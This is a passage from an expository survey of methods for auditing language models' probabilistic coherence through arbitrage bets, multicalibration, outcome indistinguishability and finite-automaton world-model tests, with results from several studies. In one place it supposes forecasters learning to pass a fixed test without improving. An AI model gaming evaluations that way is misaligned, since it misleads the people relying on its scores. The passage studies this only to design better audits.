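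Bets against the main model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, earned an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. These profits are small, but rounding could account for at most 0.00005. At the other extreme, bets against Mistral Small 3.2 earned an average guaranteed profit of 0.199. The guaranteed profit is also the distance from coherence, so making Mistral's 14 answers coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 0.2.

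GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, which included much newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models are not always more coherent, at least on this task and with each provider's default reasoning settings. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B as their main model partly because it did well in early exploration on other data, so its results probably understate the incoherence of a typical model.

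Accuracy varied much less than coherence. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the largest average profit was almost 100 times the smallest. The models still ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit but only 32 in accuracy. Daily stock returns are mostly noise, so even a good forecaster shows little measurable advantage in accuracy over 100 stock-days, whereas the profit doesn't depend on the outcomes.

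For questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years later, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for questions about the next day's return.

### Questions that connect two stocks or two days

To measure how much links between claims add to the profit, Andrews and Sarkar showed the main model the returns of two stocks. They asked it the 14 questions about each stock and 16 joint questions, such as whether both stocks would fall sharply on the same day. Adding the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024 compared with betting on the two sets of 14 alone. This increase was larger than the entire profit in the basic one-stock test.

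Questions that linked several days had a similar effect. The prompts also mentioned how many days ahead the forecasts would go, and this wording alone changed the answers about the first day. One-day and four-day forecasts are therefore hard to compare, but for any given number of days, adding questions that linked the days increased the profit.

These comparisons change both the number of questions and the links between them. The test with "linked" and "dispersed" sets isolates the effect of the links, because every set contains eight claims. Linked sets, in which some joint claims add up exactly to another claim, gave a higher average profit than dispersed ones, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

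### How the tester asks

Profits from betting against the model on the same 14 questions varied widely with the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar found that the main model became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when it had to count those frequencies itself and then apply judgment. Naming the company made it slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline had a much larger effect. More information can therefore make a model's answers less consistent, even if it makes some of them better.

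The testers inserted one of seven short, irrelevant notes in which an imaginary user mentioned, for example, drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70 percent. Most of these notes also significantly increased the profit. The largest increases came from the note in which the user felt optimistic and the one in which the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent. At worst, irrelevant context increased incoherence by an order of magnitude.

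Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because the model nearly always gave the same answer. Asking related questions together helped far more. Putting a claim and its complement in one prompt lowered the profit, although pairing more loosely related claims raised it. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt lowered the profit almost to the level that rounding would produce.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about politics, business and war. They ran three kinds of test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, with ten scenarios for each. One test compared a claim with its negation, another compared two wordings of the same claim, and the third used six nested claims, such as a share price falling below lower and lower thresholds.

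With each question in a separate chat, the models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. Some of Gemini's answers were:

| Test | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by a given date: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| Nesting | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass: 60% | Russia controls at least 75% of Donbass: 80% |
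| Rewording | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemini gave contradictory answers in only 3 of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in 1. A model whose earlier answer of 35 percent is already in the chat only has to subtract it from 100 to stay consistent.

The rates for separate chats probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, however small, and the models' settings allowed some randomness in their answers. Six nested claims form 15 pairs, any of which could be in the wrong order. Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal voting and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily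 without striking it down. Still, the violations in the table are too large to dismiss as noise or ambiguity.

The rest of the study suggests that the models can apply the laws of probability when they have all the information they need. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from a measurement, given all the relevant probabilities. Gemma gave the most likely protein a probability of 0.643 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.967, the correct value, with it. In separate chats, however, the models can't see their other answers.

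Asking linked questions in separate sessions is the appropriate test for a system like LawZero's Predictor, which by design has no memory of earlier queries. Putting them all in one prompt would mostly test whether the model can keep a single list of answers consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar see the good results with joint questions as a reason to train models to work through related events before answering. They suggest using the linear program as a reward, since it gives an exact score for a whole set of answers. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Isaiah Andrews had already proposed using betting profits as a training penalty that needs no examples of correct answers, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* trains the bettor as well. But a system can be coherent without using any information about the case. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a system choosing among three labels could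 pass all the tests in that study by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every complement 2/3. Any reward for coherence would therefore have to be combined with one for accuracy.

### Newer models and contrary results

Some recent results are much more favourable to the models. *Beyond Calibration*, which tested 480 pairs of claims and negations, cites a finding that GPT-5's probabilities for such pairs add up to almost exactly 1. By contrast, the sums from the GPT-5.1 forecaster used by Yuan and colleagues had a root-mean-square error of about 0.22. The two results need not conflict, because the GPT-5.1 forecaster searched the web separately for each question and may well have found different evidence for a claim and its negation. It did better on questions from economic and other datasets than on questions from prediction markets, where the news probably matters more.

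*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, the rule behind the expected evidence check. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times as incoherent as the most coherent. Longer reasoning made no difference. When incoherence persisted on an item, the model's answer was more likely to be wrong. Paleka and colleagues similarly found that checks on conditional probabilities are among the best guides to accuracy.

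Kotawala studied systems that divide a problem among several models. In one example, four models were each given a different part of the AI industry and estimated the chance that the largest American AI IPO of 2026 would come from it. The four parts covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1.

In the main experiment, Kotawala first made each of four models' answers to a full set of claims coherent, then picked one of the models at random to supply the answer to each claim. The combined answers were incoherent in 94 percent of the sets of rival outcomes. A second panel of stronger models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without reasoning, was incoherent more often, in 98 percent of cases, but its errors were smaller. The average distance to the nearest coherent list of answers, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was 0.118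 for the first panel and 0.072 for the second.

Much of this incoherence comes from disagreement between models. Replacing the four models with four runs of a single model cut the average distance for rival outcomes to 0.058, about half the original figure. In another test, a frontier reasoning model could consult the others as often as it liked before submitting one final list, and all 200 of its lists were coherent. This took nearly seven times as many calls, but it confirms that a strong model can produce coherent answers if it considers the claims together.

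### Which questions exposed the most

The next table compares failure rates for different kinds of check. The GPT-4o mini and o1-mini columns come from Paleka and colleagues' news questions, where a score of at least 0.01 counts as a failure. The last column comes from Kotawala's first panel, where any deviation counts, so rates can be compared only within a column.

| Check | Form of the rule | GPT-4o mini | o1-mini | Four-model panel |
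|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete set of rival outcomes | Equality | – | – | 94% |
| Conditional | Equality | 88% | 66% | – |
| Negation | Equality | 43% | 52% | 66% |
| Paraphrase | Equality | 27% | 53% | – |
| "A or B" | Inequality | 13% | 48% | 43% |
| "A and B" | Inequality | 20% | 23% | 33% |
| Consequence | Inequality | 10% | 18% | – |

Rules that require an exact equality exposed more failures than rules that only set limits. An inequality can often hold despite large errors. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.2 to "A and B", either number can be far off before "A and B" becomes more likely than A. By contrast, an error in any term of an equality breaks it unless another error cancels it. The linked sets of Andrews and Sarkar differ from the dispersed ones in that each contains one additional equality.

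Equalities with more terms also produce larger total errors, though not necessarily larger profits. The GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities for sets of three or more rival outcomes missed a sum of 1 by about 0.47, more than twice its error on negation pairs. But the bettor must spread the stake over more claims, so an error of 0.47 on a set of four outcomes guarantees a profit of 0.12 per unit staked, compared with 0.11 for an error of 0.22 on a negation pair. An auditor who ranks query sets by total error would therefore favour large sets even when they are barely more profitable.

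The studies suggest that an auditor with a limited number of questions should look for claims that fit together exactly and ask about them in separate sessions. The most direct evidence for choosing linked claims is Andrews and Sarkar's comparison of equal-sized sets, which covers only one model and one subject.

The studies provide much less evidence about contradictions that appear only when many claims are combined. Each of the ten checks in the 2024 study involves at most four claims, and all the tests by Filbry and colleagues reduce to comparing two. The linear program would catch a larger contradiction within its panel, but stock returns sorted into ranges are unlikely to contain the long rings of contradictory claims that small portfolios cannot detect.

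## Searching for profitable bets, and test classes with finite guarantees

The query sets in those studies all followed patterns their designers had chosen in advance. Logical induction removes that choice by combining all the efficient traders into one, but the combination is too slow and too insensitive to use on a real model. In practice, an auditor can instead search for the bet that wins most, either by drawing candidate bets at random or by building an adversary that learns where a model is weak.

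### Random checks and adversarial checks

Paleka and colleagues suggest reducing the computation that many checks require, particularly in training, by running a few randomly chosen checks on each question instead of all of them. Random sampling also gives a simple guarantee. Suppose an auditor defines a pool of query sets, draws 300 at random and finds no contradictions. If 1 percent of the sets were contradictory, the chance of drawing none of them would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the pool is contradictory, however large the pool is.

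The guarantee is weak against rare faults. The auditor would need about three million draws to rule out a fault rate of one in a million. A single ring of seven contradictory claims among 100 is one of 16 billion possible groups of seven, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

An adversary could find such a ring if it learned where to look. Paleka and colleagues propose an agent that writes checks it expects a forecaster to fail, to guard against forecasters that learn to pass a fixed test without becoming better at forecasting.

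Isaiah Andrews makes a similar proposal in *Revealed Rationality*, where a second, adversarial model writes new problems after seeing how much the earlier ones earned. It only has to choose the questions, because the linear program then finds the best bet on the answers. Once a set of answers passes, no further test can show that those answers are incoherent, so the auditor has to ask new questions to learn more.

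The method needs no known answers, and Andrews extends it from probabilities to choices. If a model repeatedly spends a budget on goods at changing prices, a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives a condition that holds exactly when some utility function explains all the purchases, and a program can check it from the purchases alone. Andrews also recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, within each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles need not agree.

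If an adversary finds no profitable bet, the model may be coherent, or the adversary may be too weak to find a bet that exists. A failed search is therefore much weaker evidence of coherence than 300 random draws with no violations.

### Where small models lose

Daniel Dragonevskiy built and tested such an adversary in the five experiments of *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. A theorem in the same work predicts a case where it should profit. The training text comes from two equally prolific authors, one of whom always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. Each writes in their own style 80 percent of the time and in the other's style otherwise. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in the asserting author's style and 0.2 in the denying author's style. A bettor who can query the model in both styles buys a share in the claim at 0.2 and sells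 one at 0.8, making 0.6 on two shares, or 0.3 per unit staked.

Neither answer is a mistake about the text, because style is evidence about who is writing. But when an auditor picks the style, that choice is not evidence about whether the claim is true. More data would not remove the difference between the answers, because ordinary training never compares them.

The first experiment looked for profits in four small models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. It used 600 query sets about real facts and invented objects, and asked the questions in both Russian and English. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. The profits turned out to be concentrated in a few kinds of bet:

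| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main checks together, median | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Negation in Russian, median | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Negation in English, median | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Same claim in Russian and English, mean | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

A profit of 0.151 on the same claim in two languages means the two prices differed by about 0.30 on average. The largest Qwen model did worse here than the middle one. The median profit against it was zero on capital cities and people's ages, but 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. The maximum profit from a bet on two claims is 0.5, so the model was often almost certain of two incompatible things on mountains and rivers.

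The near-zero medians also make the larger models look better than they are. A later check found that the 3B and 7B Qwen models answered close to 0 or 1 on almost everything, including claims about invented objects, for which they could have had no evidence. Answers that extreme often satisfy checks on paraphrases and conjunctions automatically. SmolLM3's answers were more sensible, with higher confidence about real things than about invented ones.

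Some of the early profits came from measurement errors. Dragonevskiy read each probability from the first token of the model's answer, and three faults distorted the readings. In one, the letter for an answer option matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers. A filter for malformed answers missed all three faults, but bets across formats exposed them. An auditor who finds a very large profit should therefore check the measuring procedure before attributing the profit to the model.

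### Training against the best small trader

The second experiment trained the 1.5B model. In the control runs, the model was trained only to answer factual questions. In the other runs, training also added a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader with k = 2. A formula gives the best bet on two claims, so no search was necessary. For a claim priced at p and its negation at q, the profit is |p + q − 1|/2, and for one claim priced at p and r in two formats, it is |p − r|/2.

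The penalty nearly eliminated negation profits, but two of the four runs collapsed, with accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons falling to chance. In these runs, the model either answered about 0.5 to everything or gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth. One of the other runs worked as intended, with a negation profit of 0.006 and accuracy as good as in the control runs.

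The third experiment added a calibration term, which penalizes the squared difference between the model's answer and the truth on claims whose truth is known. It left claims about invented objects free, because 0.5 is a reasonable answer to those. It also reduced the weight of the trader's profit to 0.3 and kept the best checkpoint from each run. The last column of the table comes from this experiment and averages ten runs, and the two middle columns average four each:

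| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and trader | Facts, trader and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median profit | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats, mean profit | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, mean profit (no training) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% | 91% |

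Eight of the ten runs stayed stable, the minimum Dragonevskiy had required. Four more runs with the trader's weight back at 1 also kept high accuracy, so the lower weight does not explain the improvement. The choice of checkpoints may explain part of it.

The ladder theorem does not guarantee that pressure from traders with k = 2 will remove contradictions among three claims, and Dragonevskiy predicted that it would not. The prediction held for conjunctions, where profit went from 0.070 to 0.069 in the second experiment. It failed for transitivity (if X is higher than Y and Y is higher than Z, then X is higher than Z), which improved in all ten runs of the third experiment. But the model was nearly coherent on transitivity before any training, and training on facts alone made it about five times worse. The trader's main benefit on this untrained pattern was preventing that damage.

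### A trader that learns, and training without one

The fourth experiment replaced the formula with a small neural network that learned which bets to place. It divided a fixed budget among eight candidates. Four were genuine bets on related claims, and four were decoys that treated pairs of unrelated claims as negations of each other. The network's inputs were the prices and a few surface features, such as negation words and shared vocabulary, with no labels marking the genuine bets. The share of its budget placed on genuine bets rose from about half to 75 percent. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as the one trained against the formula, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons was lower, at 74 percent, and less stable.

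The same experiment repeated the formula-based training on the 7B model. Negation profits fell from 0.118 to zero, and profits across formats roughly halved, but one of the four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the stability requirement. Four later runs with a weaker trader or a stronger calibration term all stayed stable, so the instability probably came from reusing the small model's settings.

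The fifth experiment removed the trader and kept the calibration term. The median profit on negation still fell from 0.282 to 0.118, so calibration accounts for part of the gain on that check and the trader for the rest. Across formats, calibration alone did not reduce the mean profit, which was 0.137, compared with 0.116 in the control runs and 0.041 with the trader.

The method also worked on a model from another family, Phi-3.5-mini, where the mean negation profit fell from 0.221 to 0.076 and accuracy on facts rose slightly. Dragonevskiy tested whether the model had merely memorized a phrase by replacing "it is not the case that" with "it is false that", which did not appear in training. The median profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the control runs' 0.126.

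These results show that an adversary can supply a training signal that a calibration term does not. They are weaker evidence that an adversary can search for profitable bets, because the learned trader chose among eight ready-made bets, half of them genuine, while an auditor's adversary would have to compose its own from ordinary language. The test questions also came from the same templates as the training questions, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

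### Bets on groups of people

Research on fair prediction has produced classes of tests that do come with error bounds, but the tests need observed outcomes. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, consider a lender that predicts whether applicants will repay. Suppose half the members of a community are certain to repay and the other half are certain to default. A lender that gives every member a 0.5 probability of repaying is perfectly calibrated on the community as a whole, yet it treats the reliable half unfairly. If the available data identify that half, the lender should have distinguished them from the rest.

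Their remedy is multicalibration, which compares each probability v that the predictor gives with the average true probability of the people who receive it, separately within each group in a collection C. The predictor is α-multicalibrated on C if, in every group, the two differ by at most α for every v, after at most a fraction α of the group's members are set aside.

Each comparison corresponds to a simple trader that buys or sells one share for every member of group S priced at v. The trader's average gain per share is the calibration error, so multicalibration limits what any trader of this kind can win. The collection C might contain all groups defined by a combination of four attributes. At the extreme, it could contain every group that a polynomial-size circuit can identify, which would make it closely related to the class of efficient traders.

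The number of outcomes needed grows slowly with the number of bets. Suppose an auditor fixes a list of a million such bets before seeing any outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, about 88,000 independent cases are enough to have 95 percent confidence that every bet's estimated average gain is within 0.01 of the true value. For a trillion bets, about 157,000 cases are enough. These gains are averaged over all cases, so for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, a margin of 0.01 overall is a margin of 0.1 per member.

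Training a multicalibrated predictor takes more data, because each correction changes who receives which probability and so creates new comparisons. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it is enough to have a number of cases proportional to

log |C| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest share of the population that any group may have. Halving α multiplies the requirement by about 45.

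### Finding the losing group

Computing time is the larger obstacle. The simplest audit tries every group in turn, but a class worth auditing may be far too large for that. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues link the search to weak agnostic learning, a well-studied problem. The learner receives labelled examples and a promise that some rule in a given class agrees with the labels noticeably more often than chance. It has to find a rule, from any class, that also beats chance. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the labels well.

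An auditor can turn the search for a losing group into a weak agnostic learning problem by labelling each person with the predictor's error, the outcome minus the stated probability. If the predictor assigns probabilities that are too low for some group, membership of that group predicts positive errors, and a weak agnostic learner will find a rule that predicts them too. The reduction also works in reverse. If half the labels in a learning problem are 1, an auditor can test a predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone, and any group the auditor finds on which 0.5 is wrong gives a rule that predicts the labels better than chance.

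Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove the equivalence for training a multicalibrated predictor. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves an equivalence for auditing, where the auditor must produce a witness to the violation. It also covers predictions with more than two possible outcomes.

Agnostic learning is hard for many natural classes of rules, as an example from cryptography shows. Suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key determines the outcomes, which look like coin flips to anyone without the key. A bettor who knows the key wins every bet against a predictor that always assigns probability 0.5. A few hundred outcomes would be enough to identify the key by trying every possibility, but no known method could finish the search. The auditor therefore can't find the profitable trader, even though the data prove that one exists. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,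 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the time needed must, in the worst case, grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

In practice, an auditor would use an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the model's errors. Any group the algorithm finds is evidence against the model if the model also loses money on that group in fresh data. If the algorithm finds nothing, the guarantee covers only the groups it was certain to find.

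### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a different test, which is whether real outcomes can be told apart from outcomes simulated using the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor gives an event a probability of 0.7, the real outcome is whether the event happened, and the simulated outcome is the toss of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. A distinguisher is a program that takes a case with one of these outcomes and outputs yes or no. The predictor is outcome-indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers, up to ε, if for every program in the class, the probabilities of outputting yes on real and simulated outcomes differ by at most ε.

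This definition also turns out to describe betting. Let A(i, 1) be 1 if the distinguisher says yes to case i when the event happened, and 0 otherwise, and let A(i, 0) be the same when it did not. In their proof, Dwork and colleagues show that the difference equals the average, over all cases, of

(true probability − stated probability) × (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0))

The advantage of a distinguisher A equals the expected gain per case of a trader who buys A(i, 1) − A(i, 0) shares in each case i at the predictor's price. If the advantage is 0.05, the trader earns 0.05 per case on average.

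Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, using a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival:

| Level | What the board sees | What passing requires |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files and outcomes | Roughly, correct averages in every group |
| Sample access | The stated probability for each of those patients as well | Roughly, multicalibration |
| Oracle access | Answers about any other patient the board asks about | More than multicalibration |
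| Code access | The program itself | The most |

A check on linked claims needs at least oracle access, because the auditor has to choose the questions. A board that can ask about further patients can run much stronger tests than one with the same computing power that sees only past predictions. Dwork and colleagues regard this as a scientific argument for giving auditors the right to query the risk-scoring programs that courts use.

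The developer can also use a successful distinguisher to improve the predictor. Each correction reduces the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. That average can't exceed 1, so with ε = 0.1 the process ends after at most 133 corrections. Arbitrage repairs, which use no outcomes, have no such guarantee and have sometimes made forecasts less accurate.

At the two lower levels, a predictor only somewhat larger than the distinguishers can always pass, however complicated the world is. This is no longer true at the upper levels, because a distinguisher can use the predictor's answers in its own calculations. Suppose some questions require a moderately hard calculation, and others require a harder one that breaks down into several moderate ones. A fast distinguisher can check an answer to a harder question by asking the predictor the moderate ones. With a long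 enough chain of such questions, passing the fast distinguishers can require calculations that none of them could do alone. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about the difficulty of certain counting problems, that in some worlds no efficient predictor passes all the fast distinguishers. An auditor with query access may therefore find faults that every efficient model would share.

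Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability both compare predictions with what happened, so they can't test forecasts about 2028 or estimates of someone's intentions. Their guarantees are also averages over cases like those in the sample, so a model can pass even if it fails on one unusual but important question in a million.

### Worlds with a finite number of states

An auditor can write down a complete list of tests for some artificial worlds. A deterministic finite automaton is a world with a finite number of states, where each move from a state either leads to one next state or is illegal. A street map is an example, with positions as states and turns as moves. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two states in the smallest automaton that describes a given world, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. The shortest such sequence never has more moves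 than the automaton has states, so the list of necessary tests is finite.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use the theorem to test models that predict the next move. Their compression test, which resembles a paraphrase check, checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state. Their distinction test takes routes to two different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that distinguish them. A model that treats every state alike passes the compression test but fails the distinction test, so using both catches uninformative answers that coherence checks miss.

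Testing only whether a model's next move is legal can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using the board state, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan, using 4,580 intersections and the start and end points of real taxi rides. The models never saw a map. They found valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new trips, but the new tests told a different story:

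| Routes used for training | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recall is the share of distinguishing continuations that the model also treats differently. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Such faults can matter in use. When one turn in ten was a forced random detour, the models trained on shortest routes almost never reached the destination, though the random-walk model still did.

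The tests gave similar results for Othello and seating puzzles. A model trained on championship games of Othello scored 0.00 on compression, and one trained on random games scored 0.98. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set of three-person seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 on compression. The best of the eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.53.

The theorem's completeness does not fully carry over to these scores. There are too many continuations to try them all, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 for each pair of routes. If the model treats 2 percent of continuations differently for the two routes, 30 samples will miss the fault more than half the time, so the compression scores are too high. The scores also depend on how probable a move must be to count as allowed. With a threshold of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the random-walk model's compression rose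 to 0.99, but its recall fell to 0.11.

A later test looks at how a model learns new tasks instead of which moves it allows. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict gravitational force. Its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. Othello models adapted to new tasks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. These models had apparently learned little more about the state than their original task required, so an auditor who asks only questions like those in the training data could easily miss the gaps.

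### What each method keeps of the trader ideal

The full class of traders combines a stated class of tests, a procedure that covers the whole class, and a limit on the profit from any test. Each practical method lacks at least one of these or needs information that an auditor may not have.

| Method | Class of tests | Search | Error bound after a pass | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | A stated pool of query sets | Random draws | On the share of contradictory sets in the pool | Logical relations |
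| Trained trader | Whatever bets the network can place | Training on profit | None | Logical relations |
| Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability | Stated groups or distinguishers | Exhaustive, or a learning algorithm | On the average error each test could find, if the search covers the class | Observed outcomes |
| Myhill-Nerode tests | All continuations from all pairs of states | Random draws in practice | Exact if exhaustive, statistical if sampled | The true automaton |

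Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability come closest to the ideal when outcomes are available. When outcomes are unavailable and the true automaton is unknown, only random checks and trained traders remain, and an auditor can combine them. The auditor trains an adversary to write profitable query sets, then stops training and randomly samples 300 new sets from it. If none contains a contradiction, the earlier calculation gives 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the sets this adversary would write are contradictory. This bound applies only to that adversary and that version of the model, so a developer who retrains the model on the results needs a new adversary and new samples.

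## What a profitable bet, or the lack of one, says about the model

Finding no contradiction in 300 sampled query sets is informative only if the auditor can recognize one. In logical induction, proofs determine which combinations of outcomes remain possible. Ordinary language has no such procedure, so a person or another model has to certify that two questions are linked. A mistaken link makes consistent answers appear to offer a sure profit. Errors in the other direction, where a flawed model passes, matter more, because a model can leave no profitable bet open and still be uninformative or consistently biased towards one outcome.

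### Who certifies that two questions are linked

Paleka and colleagues had to solve this problem for thousands of query sets. Each question has a title, a body that explains how it will resolve, and a date. Unrelated questions make strange combinations, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice harvest by 2040. Paleka and colleagues therefore had a language model score 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and kept the top 200 for each check. Another call to a language model then compared the resolution criteria and rejected, for example, any "negation" whose criteria were not the true opposite of the original's.

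That last call is the settlement procedure, so the auditor needs to know how often it is wrong. Suppose 2 percent of the approved links are faulty. A sample of 300 query sets then contains about six faulty ones, and a coherent forecaster may appear to contradict itself on all six. Faulty links are also likely to produce some of the largest profits, so a person should read the most profitable query sets before blaming the model.

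An auditor can avoid the problem by constructing questions whose links are certain, as Andrews and Sarkar did with ranges of stock returns. This limits the audit to subjects that fit such a template. Even simple templates can mislead if they contain the word "if". Suppose a model prices "the die shows a six" at 1/6 and "if the die shows a six, the number is odd" at 0. Both prices are sensible if the claims are read as ordinary English. But formal logic usually counts an "if" claim as true whenever its first half is false, so the second claim is true on five rolls out of six. An auditor who settles it that way buys one share in each claim for a total of 1/6. Exactly one of the two shares pays out on each roll, so the profit is 5/6 on two shares, or 0.42 per unit staked.

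This may explain some very large profits in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, where bets on "if" claims earned between 0.345 and 0.500 against all four models in the first experiment. Dragonevskiy expected the ambiguity and left these claims out of the main measure. Paleka and colleagues avoid the ambiguity with bets that return the stake when the condition is false.

Vague words cause a similar problem. Suppose a model gives a ceasefire by June a probability of 0.5 and a peace treaty by June a probability of 0.1. If it gives equal weight to both meanings of "over", its probability that the war will be over by June is 0.30. If it is then asked whether the war will still be going on in June, it may take only a ceasefire into account and answer 0.50. The two answers add up to 0.80 instead of 1, although the model's probabilities for a ceasefire and a treaty are consistent and only its interpretation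 of the questions differs. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to treat ambiguity as a further source of uncertainty. That would make its answers more cautious, but the two questions would still not be exact opposites.

### One claim in two styles

Even when the link is correct, what a profit shows is open to dispute. The clearest case is Dragonevskiy's example of a text by two authors who disagree about a claim. A model that predicts this text perfectly prices the claim at 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other. If ρ is the correlation between style and author, the two prices are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and a bettor who buys one share at the lower price and sells one at the higher keeps the difference, ρ. The profit is zero if style reveals nothing about the author, and rises to 1 if style reveals the author with certainty, because the model then prices the claim at 1 in one style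 and 0 in the other.

One could object that the prices reveal no error in the model, because each is a correct conditional probability. Two such probabilities can differ without contradicting each other, just as rain can be likely given dark clouds and unlikely given a clear sky.

Dragonevskiy accepts the arithmetic behind this objection but replies that the two prices have to match only if the people who deploy the model have declared the two styles equivalent. On this view, the profit reflects a mismatch between training, which rewards imitating the text, and deployment, which requires one answer per claim.

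The reply is convincing for an auditor who chooses the style by tossing a coin, since the toss can't be evidence about the claim. It is weaker for real users, whose wording often carries information. For example, a user who asks when the flooded bridge will reopen suggests that there was a flood. The auditor has to decide which differences in wording shouldn't affect the model's answers, and the profit then measures how far the answers depart from that decision. It doesn't show that the model holds two conflicting beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar make a similar point when they call coherence a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to a model's beliefs.

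LawZero's training data, which would record only that each author made a statement, should remove this source of profit. (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2 would then be probabilities that a passage's author asserted the claim. The claim itself would have one probability, perhaps 0.5 if the authors are equally reliable. But this works only if the trained network distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether someone asserted it. Bengio and colleagues list that as an assumption and propose testing it with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they concern a fact or someone's statement.

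### Coherent answers without knowledge

A model could leave the bettor without a profitable bet on seven of the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues by answering 0.5 to every question. The probabilities of a claim and its negation would add up to 1, paraphrases would get the same probability, and no consequence would be less likely than the claim that implies it. The constant answer fails both checks on chains of conditional probabilities, where 0.5 × 0.5 should equal 0.5. It also fails the check that the probability of "A or B" equals the sum of the probabilities of A and "B without A", because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, not 0.5.

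A larger panel exposes the constant answer in other ways. For example, if three rival candidates each get a probability of 0.5, the total is 1.5, which guarantees a trader a profit of 0.17 per unit staked. But a model can avoid this with arithmetic alone, without knowing anything about the subject. If it spreads its probability evenly over all possible outcomes and adds correctly, it passes every possible coherence check.

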